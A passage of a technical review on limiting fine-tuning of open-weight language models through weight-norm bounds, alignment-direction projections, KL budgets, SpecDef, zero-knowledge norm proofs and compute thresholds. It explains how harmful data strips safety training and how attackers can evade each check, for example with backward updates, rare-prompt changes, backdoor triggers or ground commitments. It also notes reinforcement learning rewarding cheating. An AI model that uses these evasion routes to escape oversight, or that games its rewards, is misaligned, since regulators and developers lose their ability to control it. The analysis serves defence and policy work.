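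Their main attack hides harmful examples in ordinary training data. In one comparison, they trained four chat models to sort news articles by topic, using 1,000 examples of which a tenth were harmful. They then measured the share of unsafe answers to new malicious requests:

| Model | Unsafe answers, ordinary LoRA | Unsafe answers, Safe LoRA | Unsafe answers, AsFT | News accuracy, ordinary LoRA | News accuracy, AsFT |
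|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 17.6% | 5.6% | 4.0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 73.6% | 26.4% | 15.2% | 90.3% | 92.3% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 49.2% | 8.4% | 5.2% | 90.3% | 87.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.0% | 8.4% | 6.0% | 88.3% | 86.6% |

The source of the harmful examples affected the results. With examples from BeaverTails, a large collection of unsafe answers, AsFT reduced Llama-2's rate from 37.2 to 14.4 per cent. When the main task was school mathematics, it reduced the rate from 56.0 to 14.4 per cent.

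It is less clear that direction explains these gains. Yang and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.0006 between the alignment direction and harmful updates. If the alignment direction V is treated as one long vector, only about 0.00004 per cent of a harmful update's squared norm lies along it, and the penalty covers the rest. AsFT would then be almost identical to an ordinary penalty on distance. There would also be hardly any movement along the alignment direction, which would explain why penalising that movement did not reduce harm. If V is instead a full-rank square matrix for each layer, the formula gives no penalty.

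None of the six baselines was a plain distance penalty, although one of them, Lisa, combines a distance constraint with other measures. A plain distance penalty barely helped in Kim, Kwak and colleagues' earlier tests on harmless data, but those tests used different data and settings. Comparing AsFT with a distance penalty of equal strength would show whether direction matters here.

#### Making the smallest correction

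*CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) also corrects the update after training, but shrinks the suspect parts instead of deleting them. It first finds the main input and output directions of V, keeping enough to account for 95 per cent of V's squared norm. It then splits the update into four blocks, depending on whether each part uses these input directions, these output directions, both or neither.

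The corrected update Δ′ minimises

½‖Δ′ − Δ‖² + ½ × (sum of λ_b × ‖Δ′_b‖² over the three blocks not fully aligned)

The first term keeps the correction small, and the second penalises movement outside the alignment directions. The solution leaves the fully aligned block unchanged and divides every other block by 1 + λ_b. Each λ_b is the block's squared norm divided by the sum of the aligned block's squared norm and 5 per cent of the whole update's squared norm.

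In the example, the aligned block is the top-left entry, 0.3. The reference value is 0.09 + 0.05 × 0.27 = 0.1035. For the two entries of 0.1, λ_b is 0.01/0.1035 = 0.097, so each shrinks only to 0.091. For the bottom-right entry, λ_b is 0.16/0.1035 = 1.55, so it shrinks from 0.4 to 0.157. The norm of the whole update falls from 0.52 to 0.36. A final step finds the closest update with the original LoRA rank.

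The correction does not cap the update's size. Multiplying the whole update by 100 leaves every λ_b unchanged, so the corrected update also becomes 100 times as large.

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested the method on two small chat models, using 19,000 examples of following detailed instructions and 1,000 unsafe examples:

| Version | Llama-3.2-3B: harmful compliance | Llama-3.2-3B: instruction score | Gemma-3-4B: harmful compliance | Gemma-3-4B: instruction score |
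|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.7% | 73.6% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 60.6% | 83.0% | 48.9% | 84.4% |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1% | 80.9% | 4.0% | 85.1% |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | 79.2% | 1.4% | 85.8% |

On Llama, the correction removed all the added harm and kept about 60 per cent of the gain in following instructions. On Gemma, it kept the whole gain. But the test counted any answer without a recognised refusal phrase as compliance, and the correction was not compared with shrinking the whole update uniformly. Safety often survives small weight changes but collapses under larger ones, so uniform shrinking might also have restored refusals before it removed the new skill.

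#### Whether the alignment direction is about safety

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* makes the main objection to these methods. It tested five Llama and Qwen models by keeping only the part of each update that lay along V's main directions. Compared with keeping an equally large part along random directions, this preserved more of the accuracy gained from training on mathematics and more of the harm caused by training on harmful data. V's main directions therefore seem to be ones in which any training is unusually effective, whether useful or harmful.

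They also trained models on mathematics data with 20 per cent harmful examples mixed in. For Qwen2.5-3B, this raised accuracy from 61 to 73 per cent and a harmfulness score from 1.47 to 1.99 on a scale of 1 to 5. One version with part of the update removed had an accuracy of 65 per cent and a harmfulness score of 1.69, so it kept a third of the accuracy gain and about two-fifths of the increase in harmfulness. They conclude that restricting these directions controls how much behaviour changes but not whether the change is good or bad.

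The CSULoRA results are more encouraging, perhaps because only 5 per cent of the training data was harmful or because the method uses both input and output directions. Still, Marchenko Breneur and colleagues describe V as a proxy that may capture other learning along with safety, and they offer no formal guarantee.

A hostile fine-tuner can get around the constraint more simply by moving backwards along V. In the example, the update with rows (−0.5, 0) and (0, 0) turns the aligned matrix back into the unaligned one. The exact projection and CSULoRA both leave this update unchanged, and AsFT's penalty on it is zero. A norm limit below 0.5 would block it, so a limit on size could usefully supplement a limit on direction. A rule could also forbid backward movement, but *Safe LoRA* warns that attackers who know how such a defence works may adapt.

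### Protecting the directions a capability uses

In *Fora*, Zhou and Xie (2026) start from the inputs that matter instead of the weights. Some earlier methods protect the directions that a weight matrix stretches most, assuming that large weights mark important functions. Zhou and Xie argue that these directions aggregate everything the model has learned, and that a particular capability may use quite different ones.

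For example, a matrix with 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere stretches the first input direction most. But if translation produces only inputs along the second direction, such as (0, 1), protecting the first direction doesn't protect translation. Adding 1 to the second diagonal entry would double the output on every translation input, while adding 100 to the first would leave those outputs unchanged, even though that update's norm is 100 times as large.

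Fora finds the directions to protect by running the model on sample inputs for the capability, without needing the correct answers. In each layer, it records the vectors that reach the weight matrix and takes the 16 directions in which they vary most as the columns of Q. It then multiplies the main part of the update on the right by I − QQᵀ. For any input that lies entirely in the protected directions, this part of the update contributes zero, however large it is. In the spillover theorem's terms, the projection removes the tangent-space overlap for those inputs in that matrix. A second projection protects the matrix's main output directions, and a small separate component allows slight adjustments to the protected capability.

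Zhou and Xie taught Qwen3-1.7B to convert sentences into logical formulas while trying to preserve its ability to translate. Lower perplexity means better translation:

| Method | Accuracy on new task | Translation perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new task | – | 4.35 |
| Full fine-tuning | 99.0% | 4.74 |
| L2-SP distance penalty | 98.5% | 4.75 |
| Protecting the matrix's largest directions | 98.9% | 4.86 |
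| Fora | 98.7% | 4.39 |

Neither the distance penalty nor protecting the largest directions helped. In the reverse experiment, which taught translation to a model that was good at mathematics, full fine-tuning lowered mathematics accuracy by 2.3 points and Fora lowered it by 0.9, but translation was slightly worse with Fora.

This is good evidence that the choice of direction matters, but it comes from small losses of skill in one small model. To protect refusals, a developer could build Q from harmful requests, though Zhou and Xie did not test this. The exact guarantee for one matrix does not extend to the whole model, because sixteen directions capture only part of each input and changes in earlier layers can alter the vectors that reach later ones. A request in an unfamiliar style might also use directions that the sample inputs missed.

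### A budget for changes in behaviour

A KL budget limits changes in the outputs directly. For a single prompt, the KL divergence of the fine-tuned model from the base model is

sum over all answers y of p_new(y) × ln(p_new(y)/p_base(y))

measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If the base model gives an answer a probability of about 2 in a billion (e⁻²⁰) and the fine-tuned model gives it almost every time, the divergence is about 20 nats. A KL budget caps the average of this quantity over a chosen set of prompts.

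Such a budget avoids several problems with distances between weights. Shuffling neurons or rescaling layers doesn't affect it, because neither changes the outputs. It can also target particular behaviour. In one case, a KL penalty on a model's outputs in other fields kept its bad advice confined to medicine. But fine-tuning is meant to change some outputs, so a regulator would have to exempt the intended task or allow a larger change there.

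#### Random drift and optimisation

A KL budget may work against random drift but fail against an optimiser, because it caps only an average. If fine-tuning changes the answer to one prompt in a million by 20 nats and leaves the others alone, the average is

20/1,000,000 = 0.00002 nats

Under a limit of 0.01 nats, a fine-tuner could make 500 such changes per million prompts, while a harmless change in style that shifted every prompt by 0.02 nats would exceed that limit. Random drift is unlikely to concentrate its whole effect on the few prompts that matter, but an attacker would look for an update that does. If only one prompt in a million changed, testing 10,000 random prompts would give only a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

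The best reply is that most fine-tuners are not attackers. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a safety setting, where the aim is to prevent accidents, from a security setting, where someone tries to defeat the protection. In the safety setting, a developer could raise the budget, always measured from the original model, in small stages and test the model at each stage before allowing more change. A developer fine-tuning for an ordinary task has no reason to hide a large change in behaviour behind a rare prompt, so a growing problem would probably show up early in the tests.

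The reply is convincing for ordinary drift, but training is also optimisation, even when nobody intends harm. If reinforcement learning rewards a model for cheating in a rare situation, it favours a large change in behaviour in that situation, which adds little to the average that the budget limits.

A regulator could reduce this risk by giving dangerous prompts more weight or by setting a separate cap for each one. With a cap of 1 nat per prompt, a 20-nat change on any listed prompt would break the rule. But either method covers only the prompts on the list, and a backdoor might respond to a trigger that no tester thought to include.

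### Measuring fine-tuning inside the model

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, measure how much fine-tuning contributes to the answer to a particular prompt. Each transformer layer adds its output to a running vector. At every layer, they feed the fine-tuned model's current vector to both the fine-tuned layer and the corresponding pre-trained layer. The pre-trained layer's output is the pre-training part, P, and the difference between the two outputs is the fine-tuning part, F. The tuning contribution, TuCo, is

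TuCo = ‖sum of F‖₁ / (‖sum of P‖₁ + ‖sum of F‖₁)

The sums run over all layers at the last token of the prompt, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If the fine-tuning parts sum to a vector with norm 2 and the pre-training parts to one with norm 8, TuCo is 0.2.

Unlike a KL budget, this can reveal internal changes that have not yet affected the next token. Nuti and colleagues also prove a bound on the distance between the two models' final vectors, based on the largest fine-tuning share at any layer. But the bound grows exponentially with the number of layers, as the earlier worst-case bounds on outputs do.

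The measurements are more useful. Nuti and colleagues tested jailbreaks that add optimised strings of text, translate requests into languages with little training data, or fill the prompt with examples of harmful answers. All three kinds generally lowered TuCo. It was also lower for prompts that succeeded in getting a harmful answer than for those that failed. In Llama-2-13B, a randomly chosen successful prompt had a lower value than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 87 per cent of the time.

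These models got their safety training from fine-tuning, so a small contribution from fine-tuning was a warning sign. A cap on TuCo would wrongly favour small contributions. To judge later fine-tuning, a regulator would have to use the safety-trained assistant as the baseline instead of the pre-trained model, and even then a large contribution might be useful or harmful. Nuti and colleagues intend TuCo for analysis, not for detecting attacks.

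### Making open weights slow to retrain

A developer could also change the base model before release to make it difficult to fine-tune, rather than constrain an update or measure its effects as the approaches so far do. Rosati and colleagues considered increasing the distance between the released weights and the weights an attacker wants. They rejected this because pre-trained weights are already close to good weights for many tasks, and because earlier attempts to increase the distance had failed. This is further evidence against premise 3, that dangerous changes are large.

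SpecDef makes the loss surface extremely steep in some directions. It greatly increases the largest singular values of a few weight matrices and adds layers that cancel the effect, so the model's outputs hardly change. As in the earlier two-weight network, the rescaling changes how the model responds to a training step. Steps of normal size now ruin the model, and steps small enough to avoid this are too small for it to learn anything.

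Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef on a version of Llama-3.1-8B from which an earlier method had tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning restored this knowledge within 20 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With enough rescaling, fine-tuning broke the model at every learning rate they tried, though the rescaling itself changed scores on ordinary benchmarks by no more than about a point. None of the earlier defences they tested stopped fine-tuning at every learning rate. Of these, strict filtering of the pre-training data resisted fine-tuning longest at the highest rate, for about 126 steps, which fits the idea that teaching a model new knowledge takes more work than eliciting knowledge it already has.

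But Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker with enough knowledge can restore fast training by making the model larger. The resources this takes grow only in proportion to the model's size. In a test on a 360-million-parameter model, undoing the strongest protection took about ten times as many parameters and raised memory use from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes. They conclude that methods of this kind can prevent accidents and deter attackers with little skill or money, but cannot secure a model against well-resourced ones. SpecDef also obstructs harmless fine-tuning, because it slows training on all data.

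### What the alternatives require

To apply a norm limit, an inspector needs only the two sets of weights and a value for ε. Each alternative asks for something more:

| Approach | What it needs in addition | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA and CSULoRA | The unaligned twin | Whoever applies the correction after training |
| AsFT | The unaligned twin, or harmful examples to replace it | Whoever runs the training |
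| Fora | Sample inputs for every capability to protect | Whoever runs the training |
| KL budget | A chosen set of prompts and many runs of both models | Whoever lets the tester run the model |
| TuCo | Prompts and access to both models' internal vectors | Whoever holds the weights |
| SpecDef | Changes to the weights before release | The developer of the base model |

Some of these needs are easy to meet because many open models have a public unaligned version. Where there isn't one, Yang and colleagues estimate harmful directions by training on harmful data, then steer fine-tuning away from those directions. In tests with different amounts of training data, this reduced the average rate of unsafe answers from 14.8 to 9.0 per cent, compared with 3.2 per cent when they used the unaligned version.

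Safe LoRA, AsFT, CSULoRA and Fora can constrain fine-tuning only if whoever runs it applies them. A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers can impose them on every job, but someone who downloads the weights can leave them out. An inspector could still measure the direction of the finished update, but a fine-tuner who knew the test could train the model to pass it.

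## Setting a threshold and checking compliance

Premise 4 is that a regulator or developer can choose a suitable norm limit and check that a fine-tuned model stays within it. Computing a norm is simple arithmetic, but the formula ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε does not specify several details, including how the files store the weights and which earlier model counts as the base.

### What a rule has to specify

A rule has to specify the exact file of the base model. Developers often publish several versions under similar names, and these can be further apart than a fine-tuned model is from its base. For example, the Frobenius distance between the raw and chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B is 26, while fine-tuning the chat version on Alpaca moved it only 3.14. A regulator could publish a cryptographic hash of the approved file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single weight.

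Some weights in a fine-tuned model have no counterpart in the base. Fine-tuners often distribute a LoRA adapter as a separate file alongside the unchanged base model. An inspector who compares only the main files will find a distance of zero, however much the adapter changes the model's behaviour, so the rule should require merging the adapter into the base weights before measuring the distance. New layers and vocabulary entries also have no base weights to compare against. One option is to treat the missing base weights as zeros, so that every added weight counts towards the norm.

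The limit also has to use the norm that the test responds to. In an early version of *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (Shang and Chen, 2026), the proof scheme mentioned above limits the spectral norm of each update but uses a test that responds to the Frobenius norm. For a random update to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the Frobenius norm is about 32 times the spectral norm, so the test could reject an update that is within the limit. The current version, which Shang and Chen wrote with Yu, uses the Frobenius norm throughout its proof.

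A relative limit adjusts to the size of the model, although its strictness still depends on how the developer scaled the layers. If a model has seven billion weights of around 0.02, its norm is about 1,670, and a limit of 1 per cent allows a change with a norm of about 17. For Qwen2.5-7B, that limit would stop a fine-tuner from turning the chat model fully back into the base model, which is about 1.6 per cent away. It would allow the run on harmful requests, which moved the weights by about 0.004 per cent.

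#### Rounding

Developers often compress a finished model by rounding its weights. Suppose someone rounds every weight in a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix to the nearest multiple of 0.01. Each weight moves by up to 0.005 in either direction, and the typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.01/√12 = 0.0029. The norm of the change is then

4,096 × 0.0029 ≈ 12

Rounding moved this one matrix almost four times as far as the Alpaca run moved all of Qwen2.5-7B, although the model learned nothing from the rounding. A step of 0.01 is coarse but realistic, because simple 4-bit compression allows only 16 values, which have to be roughly that far apart to cover weights of around 0.02.

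Even the gentler rounding from 32-bit numbers to bfloat16 moves a model with seven billion such weights by about 3, roughly as far as the Alpaca run. A limit tight enough to exclude the run on harmful requests, which moved the model by 0.071, would therefore also exclude this routine conversion.

Rounding the base model in the same way before comparing doesn't solve the problem. If fine-tuning raises every weight in the matrix by 0.001, the true norm of the update is 4.1. Rounding both versions to multiples of 0.01 makes nine-tenths of the weights look unchanged and the other tenth appear to have moved by 0.01, which gives a norm of 13. A better rule would be to measure the distance before any compression, then separately check that the released model is a correctly rounded copy of the one measured.

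### Chained updates

If the regulator measures each model's weight change from the previous model, k permitted updates can move the weights as far as k × ε from the original base if they all point in the same direction, or √k × ε if they are at right angles to one another.

If each update is measured from the previous model, a limit of 3.14, the size of the weight change in the Alpaca run, would allow nine successive updates to turn Qwen's chat model back into the raw one. Measuring every model from the original starting model prevents this. The regulator also has to decide how to treat the developer's upgrades. If an upgrade becomes the new starting model, the permitted region moves with it, and the regulator would have to assess that region's safety again.

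A company that fine-tunes an already fine-tuned model may not have the original weights. It could still prove how far its own update moves the weights, and the regulator could add up the distances. If one company has certified a distance of at most 0.6 and the next certifies at most 0.3, the final model is at most 0.9 from the original. The actual distance may be smaller, because a later update can undo part of an earlier one.

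### Choosing ε

Shang and Chen suggest choosing the limit, ε, by running the intended kind of fine-tuning several times, measuring the updates, and setting ε at two to three times the norm of a legitimate update. They expect this to leave room for normal variation while excluding malicious changes, which they believe usually have a larger norm, a higher rank or more changed weights.

On Qwen2.5-7B, taking the Alpaca run as the legitimate example gives an ε between 6.3 and 9.4. This is around 90 to 130 times the distance covered by the run on harmful requests, so the limit would allow that run too. A regulator can use the procedure to determine how large a weight change ordinary users need, but the procedure has no step for finding the nearest dangerous model.

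Legitimate updates also vary in size. In the later version's tests on GPT-2, an old and small language model, updates had norms between 0.3 and 2.9, and the limit was 3.0. A fine-tuner whose task needs only 0.3 could move the weights ten times as far as necessary. Separate limits for different tasks would be tighter, but a hostile fine-tuner could claim to be working on the task with the loosest limit.

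Shang and Chen also suggest estimating the expected norm from the learning rate, the number of steps and the size of the dataset. This can give only a rough range. In the earlier example of 1,000 Adam steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the norm of one matrix's change was 1.3 or 41, depending on how consistently the steps pointed in the same direction.

### Checking when both sets of weights are available

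An inspector who has both models confirms the hash of the base model, merges any adapter, subtracts matching weights, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. For seven billion weights, this takes a few tens of billions of simple operations, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. Most of the time is spent reading two files of about 14 gigabytes each.

The running total of squared differences needs more precision than the weights. In bfloat16, adding a number to a total a few hundred times as large leaves the total unchanged. If the inspector kept the total in bfloat16 and all the squared differences were equal, the total would stop growing after a few hundred of the matrix's 16.8 million weights, and a large update would look small.

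The calculation applies only to the files the company hands over. If the company runs the model on its own servers, the inspector also has to confirm that those servers use the same weights.

### Proving the norm without revealing the weights

A company may regard its fine-tuned weights as a trade secret. Shang and colleagues therefore use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

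The base model's provider and the fine-tuner each publish a cryptographic commitment to their weights. The commitment hides the weights but prevents their owner from substituting different ones later.

The next step uses random projections. A projection gives every entry of the update a random plus or minus sign and adds up the results. For the earlier toy update, with entries 0.3 and 0.4, the result is 0.7 or −0.7 if the signs agree and 0.1 or −0.1 if they differ. Larger updates tend to give larger projections.

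The fine-tuner commits to each projection and supplies two short proofs. One shows that the projection was computed from the committed weights. The other, called a range proof, shows that the projection's absolute value is at most a cut-off τ, without revealing the value. The verifier accepts the update if all the proofs are valid.

Shang and colleagues report a proof size of 67 kilobytes per block of weights and 1.7 megabytes for GPT-2. The early version reported 3.8 megabytes for a transformer with seven billion weights. That proof took 8.2 minutes to produce on one high-end graphics processor and about a third of a second to check. According to Shang and Chen, a general-purpose proof of the same kind would exceed a gigabyte. They expect proofs for models of 70 to 500 billion weights to remain an engineering challenge.

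#### Why the published test misses most violations

The current version reports that the test caught 498 of 500 updates whose norm was 1.5 times the limit. The published formula for the cut-off can't produce that result. With m projections and a permitted error rate of δ, the formula is

τ = ε × √(2 × ln(2m/δ))

For 40 projections and δ = 0.005, this gives τ = ε × √(2 × ln 16,000) = 4.40ε.

If an update is spread over many weights, each projection behaves like a random draw from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is the update's norm. When that norm is 1.5ε, a projection has to be 4.40/1.5 = 2.93 standard deviations from zero to exceed the cut-off, which happens 0.336 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of 40 projections does so is

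1 − (1 − 0.00336)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.126

The test should therefore catch about 63 of the 500 violations.

The mistake is in the soundness argument, the part of the proof meant to show that the test catches violations. Shang and colleagues start from a correct result known as Hoeffding's inequality, under which a projection of an update with norm ‖Δ‖ exceeds a value t with probability at most

2 × exp(−t²/(2‖Δ‖²))

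This is an upper bound on the chance of a large projection. Showing that the test works requires an upper bound on the chance of a small one, because violations go undetected when all their projections are small. The appendix uses the same formula for small projections. For an update of norm 1.5ε, it concludes that a projection stays below the cut-off with a chance of at most 2.7 per cent, but the true chance is 99.7 per cent.

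According to the faulty theorem, the check should catch at least 99.5 per cent of updates with norms above about 1.35ε, or 497.5 out of 500. The reported result is consistent with that rate but not with the formula, perhaps because the experiment used a lower cut-off than the published one. A cut-off of about 2.28ε would catch 498 of the 500, but it would also reject around 60 per cent of updates exactly at the limit.

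Updates concentrated in a few weights pass the check even more easily. If a fine-tuner changes a single weight by 4ε, every projection is either 4ε or −4ε, so the update always passes, even though its norm is four times the limit.

The formula for the number of projections is also wrong. The appendix uses 4 × ln(1/δ)/ε², rounded up, which gives 3 projections for the GPT-2 limit of 3.0, while the experiment used 40. Multiplying all the weights and the limit by 10 leaves the checking problem unchanged but divides the formula's result before rounding by 100.

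#### Averaging the squared projections

The verifier could fix most of this by checking the average of the squared projections, which estimates the squared norm, instead of checking whether any single projection is too large.

In the toy example, the squared projection is 0.49 when the signs agree and 0.01 when they differ. Both cases are equally likely, so the average is 0.25, which is the square of the update's norm, 0.5. The average equals the squared norm for any update, because squaring a projection gives the sum of the squared entries plus products of different entries, and the random signs make those products cancel on average.

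With 40 projections, the estimate of the squared norm has a standard error of at most √(2/40), or 22 per cent. Suppose the verifier rejects an update if the average exceeds 1.6ε². For updates spread over many weights, the rejection rates would be:

| Norm of the update | Published cut-off | Average of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0ε (allowed) | 0.04% | 0.9% |
| 1.1ε | 0.3% | 8% |
| 1.5ε | 13% | 91% |
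| 2.0ε | 68% | over 99.9% |
| 3.0ε | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

More projections would make the test more accurate. With 200 projections and a cut-off of 1.45ε², it would wrongly reject fewer than one in 10,000 updates at the limit and miss fewer than one in 10,000 at 1.5ε. Detecting smaller violations takes many more projections. The early version claims to miss fewer than one in a billion updates that are more than 10 per cent over the limit. Averaging would need around 8,000 projections to do that without rejecting updates at the limit.

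Averaging the squared projections also works when an update is concentrated in a few weights. If only one weight changes, every squared projection equals the squared norm, so the estimate is exact. The fine-tuner could still keep the projections secret by proving only that the sum of their squares is below the cut-off.

#### When to choose the random signs

The fine-tuner must not know the signs before committing to the weights. Otherwise, they could choose an enormous update whose 40 projections are all zero. The update would only have to satisfy 40 equations, and a single large matrix has millions of weights to adjust.

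A standard solution is to calculate the signs from the commitments by a fixed public procedure, as the appendix does in a related proof about the number of changed weights. But a dishonest company could then make new commitments in private until it got signs that let its violation pass. If the check misses one violation in 200, the company would need about 200 attempts on average. The verifier should therefore choose the signs after receiving the commitments, or require enough projections to make passing by chance practically impossible.

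#### What a sound proof would leave open

Even with a corrected test, the proof would apply only to the committed weights. A company could commit to a compliant model and run a different one for its customers. The company would need to combine the norm proof with a proof that an answer came from the committed model, which other zero-knowledge systems can provide.

Because the proof constrains weights and not behaviour, Shang and Chen recommend using it alongside behavioural tests, attempts to provoke harmful answers, and output monitoring.

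The scheme includes separate proofs for limits on rank and on the number of changed weights. These use exact algebra instead of estimates, so the error in the norm proof doesn't carry over to them. But rounding can still make an honest fine-tuner fail the rank test. Merging a rank-8 LoRA update into the base weights and rounding the result adds a tiny error to almost every weight, so the difference from the base model will usually have full rank.

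### Rules that count compute

Existing rules for modified models are based on compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI models, someone who modifies another company's model should become its provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Using more than one-third of the original training compute for the modification is an indicator of such a change. The threshold is relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model, and a norm limit might be relative for much the same reason.

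If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ operations if that model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ otherwise.

Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than these thresholds. By a common approximation included in the guidelines, training compute is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. For Llama-3-8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives 7.2 × 10²³ operations. A modifier would have to train it on another 5 trillion tokens to reach the one-third threshold. Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens uses 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 1/500,000 of that threshold. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently qualify and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

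The EU threshold also has a more modest purpose than a norm limit. A modifier who crosses it takes on legal duties, such as documenting the changes and the new training data. The argument for norm limits assumes that every modification below the limit is safe, but the European Commission does not claim this for its threshold. The Commission says its guidelines are not legally binding, although it bases its enforcement on them.

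#### Adding the base model's compute

Compute rules have a similar chaining problem, because pre-training and fine-tuning can each stay below a threshold that their total exceeds. The guidelines prevent this by treating all of a provider's work on a model as part of one lifecycle and adding up the compute. If a provider uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations for pre-training and another 3 × 10²⁴ for fine-tuning, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ for presumed systemic risk.

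Likewise, anyone who starts from existing weights or merges several models must include the compute that produced those weights in the estimated cumulative total. This is the guidelines' closest counterpart to measuring every update from the original base.

A gap seems to remain when a different company does the fine-tuning. Suppose it adds 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold for systemic risk. But the company would not become a provider under the indicative test, because its modification uses slightly less than one-third of the original compute. Several companies could also modify the model in turn, each using just under a third of the original compute.

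The guidelines treat distillation differently, excluding the compute used to train the parent model but including the compute used to generate synthetic training data that isn't publicly accessible. A norm limit on the parent also would not cover distillation or other gains outside the weights.

#### How compute compares with distance

The same modifications can rank differently by compute and by distance. Reinforcement learning may use a lot of compute to generate and score answers while moving the weights by only 0.1 or 0.2 per cent. Shuffling a model's neurons takes no training compute but moves the weights a long way. Someone who has both an aligned model and its raw counterpart can also move from one to the other by subtraction, without further training.

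*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, calls training compute the best available proxy for a model's potential capabilities before deployment. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and outside parties such as cloud companies may be able to check it without seeing proprietary information. It also tracks the cost of training, so the rules fall on the developers with the most resources.

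A norm limit lacks these advantages. Nobody knows the exact norm until training is over, a cloud company can't infer it from how long its chips ran, and an update with a large norm may cost very little to train. The main advantage of a norm limit is that an inspector can measure the norm precisely from the finished weights, which contain no reliable record of the compute used. By contrast, the EU guidelines accept compute estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent.

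Erben and colleagues also warn that the link between compute and capability has weakened. Models can now become more capable by reasoning longer before they answer or by training on data generated by other models, and frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a modified one. They recommend using compute thresholds to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny, which is much easier than finding every dangerous fine-tuned version.

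#### Treaty proposals

A draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a separate limit for fine-tuning. *Article IV* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and post-training runs above 10²³. *Article II* defines post-training to include any further training of a model that existed before the treaty took effect, so developers could not use the higher limit to extend current models. Even the lower limit would let someone train an eight-billion-weight model on about 2 trillion more tokens. Another proposal, announced in *New AI safety treaty paper out*, would require strict oversight and audits above a compute threshold.

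None of these thresholds, in the EU guidelines or the treaty proposals, limits the norm of a weight change.

#### Measuring changes in behaviour

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), another study for the Commission's research centre, proposes deciding whether a modified model counts as new by directly comparing its behaviour with the original's. The comparison can use the models' abilities on different kinds of task or their answers to individual questions. An easier option is to use a proxy, such as the amount of compute or data used in the modification, once experiments have shown that it predicts changes in behaviour. The paper leaves the choice of threshold to policymakers.

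Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider whether a provider could calculate in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model's behaviour. They know of no technique that can do this and doubt that one will appear soon. A regulator could still test the norm as a proxy by fine-tuning one base model in many ways and comparing each update's norm with the change in behaviour. That would show how well the norm predicts behavioural change for the kinds of training sampled, but not for an update chosen by an attacker.
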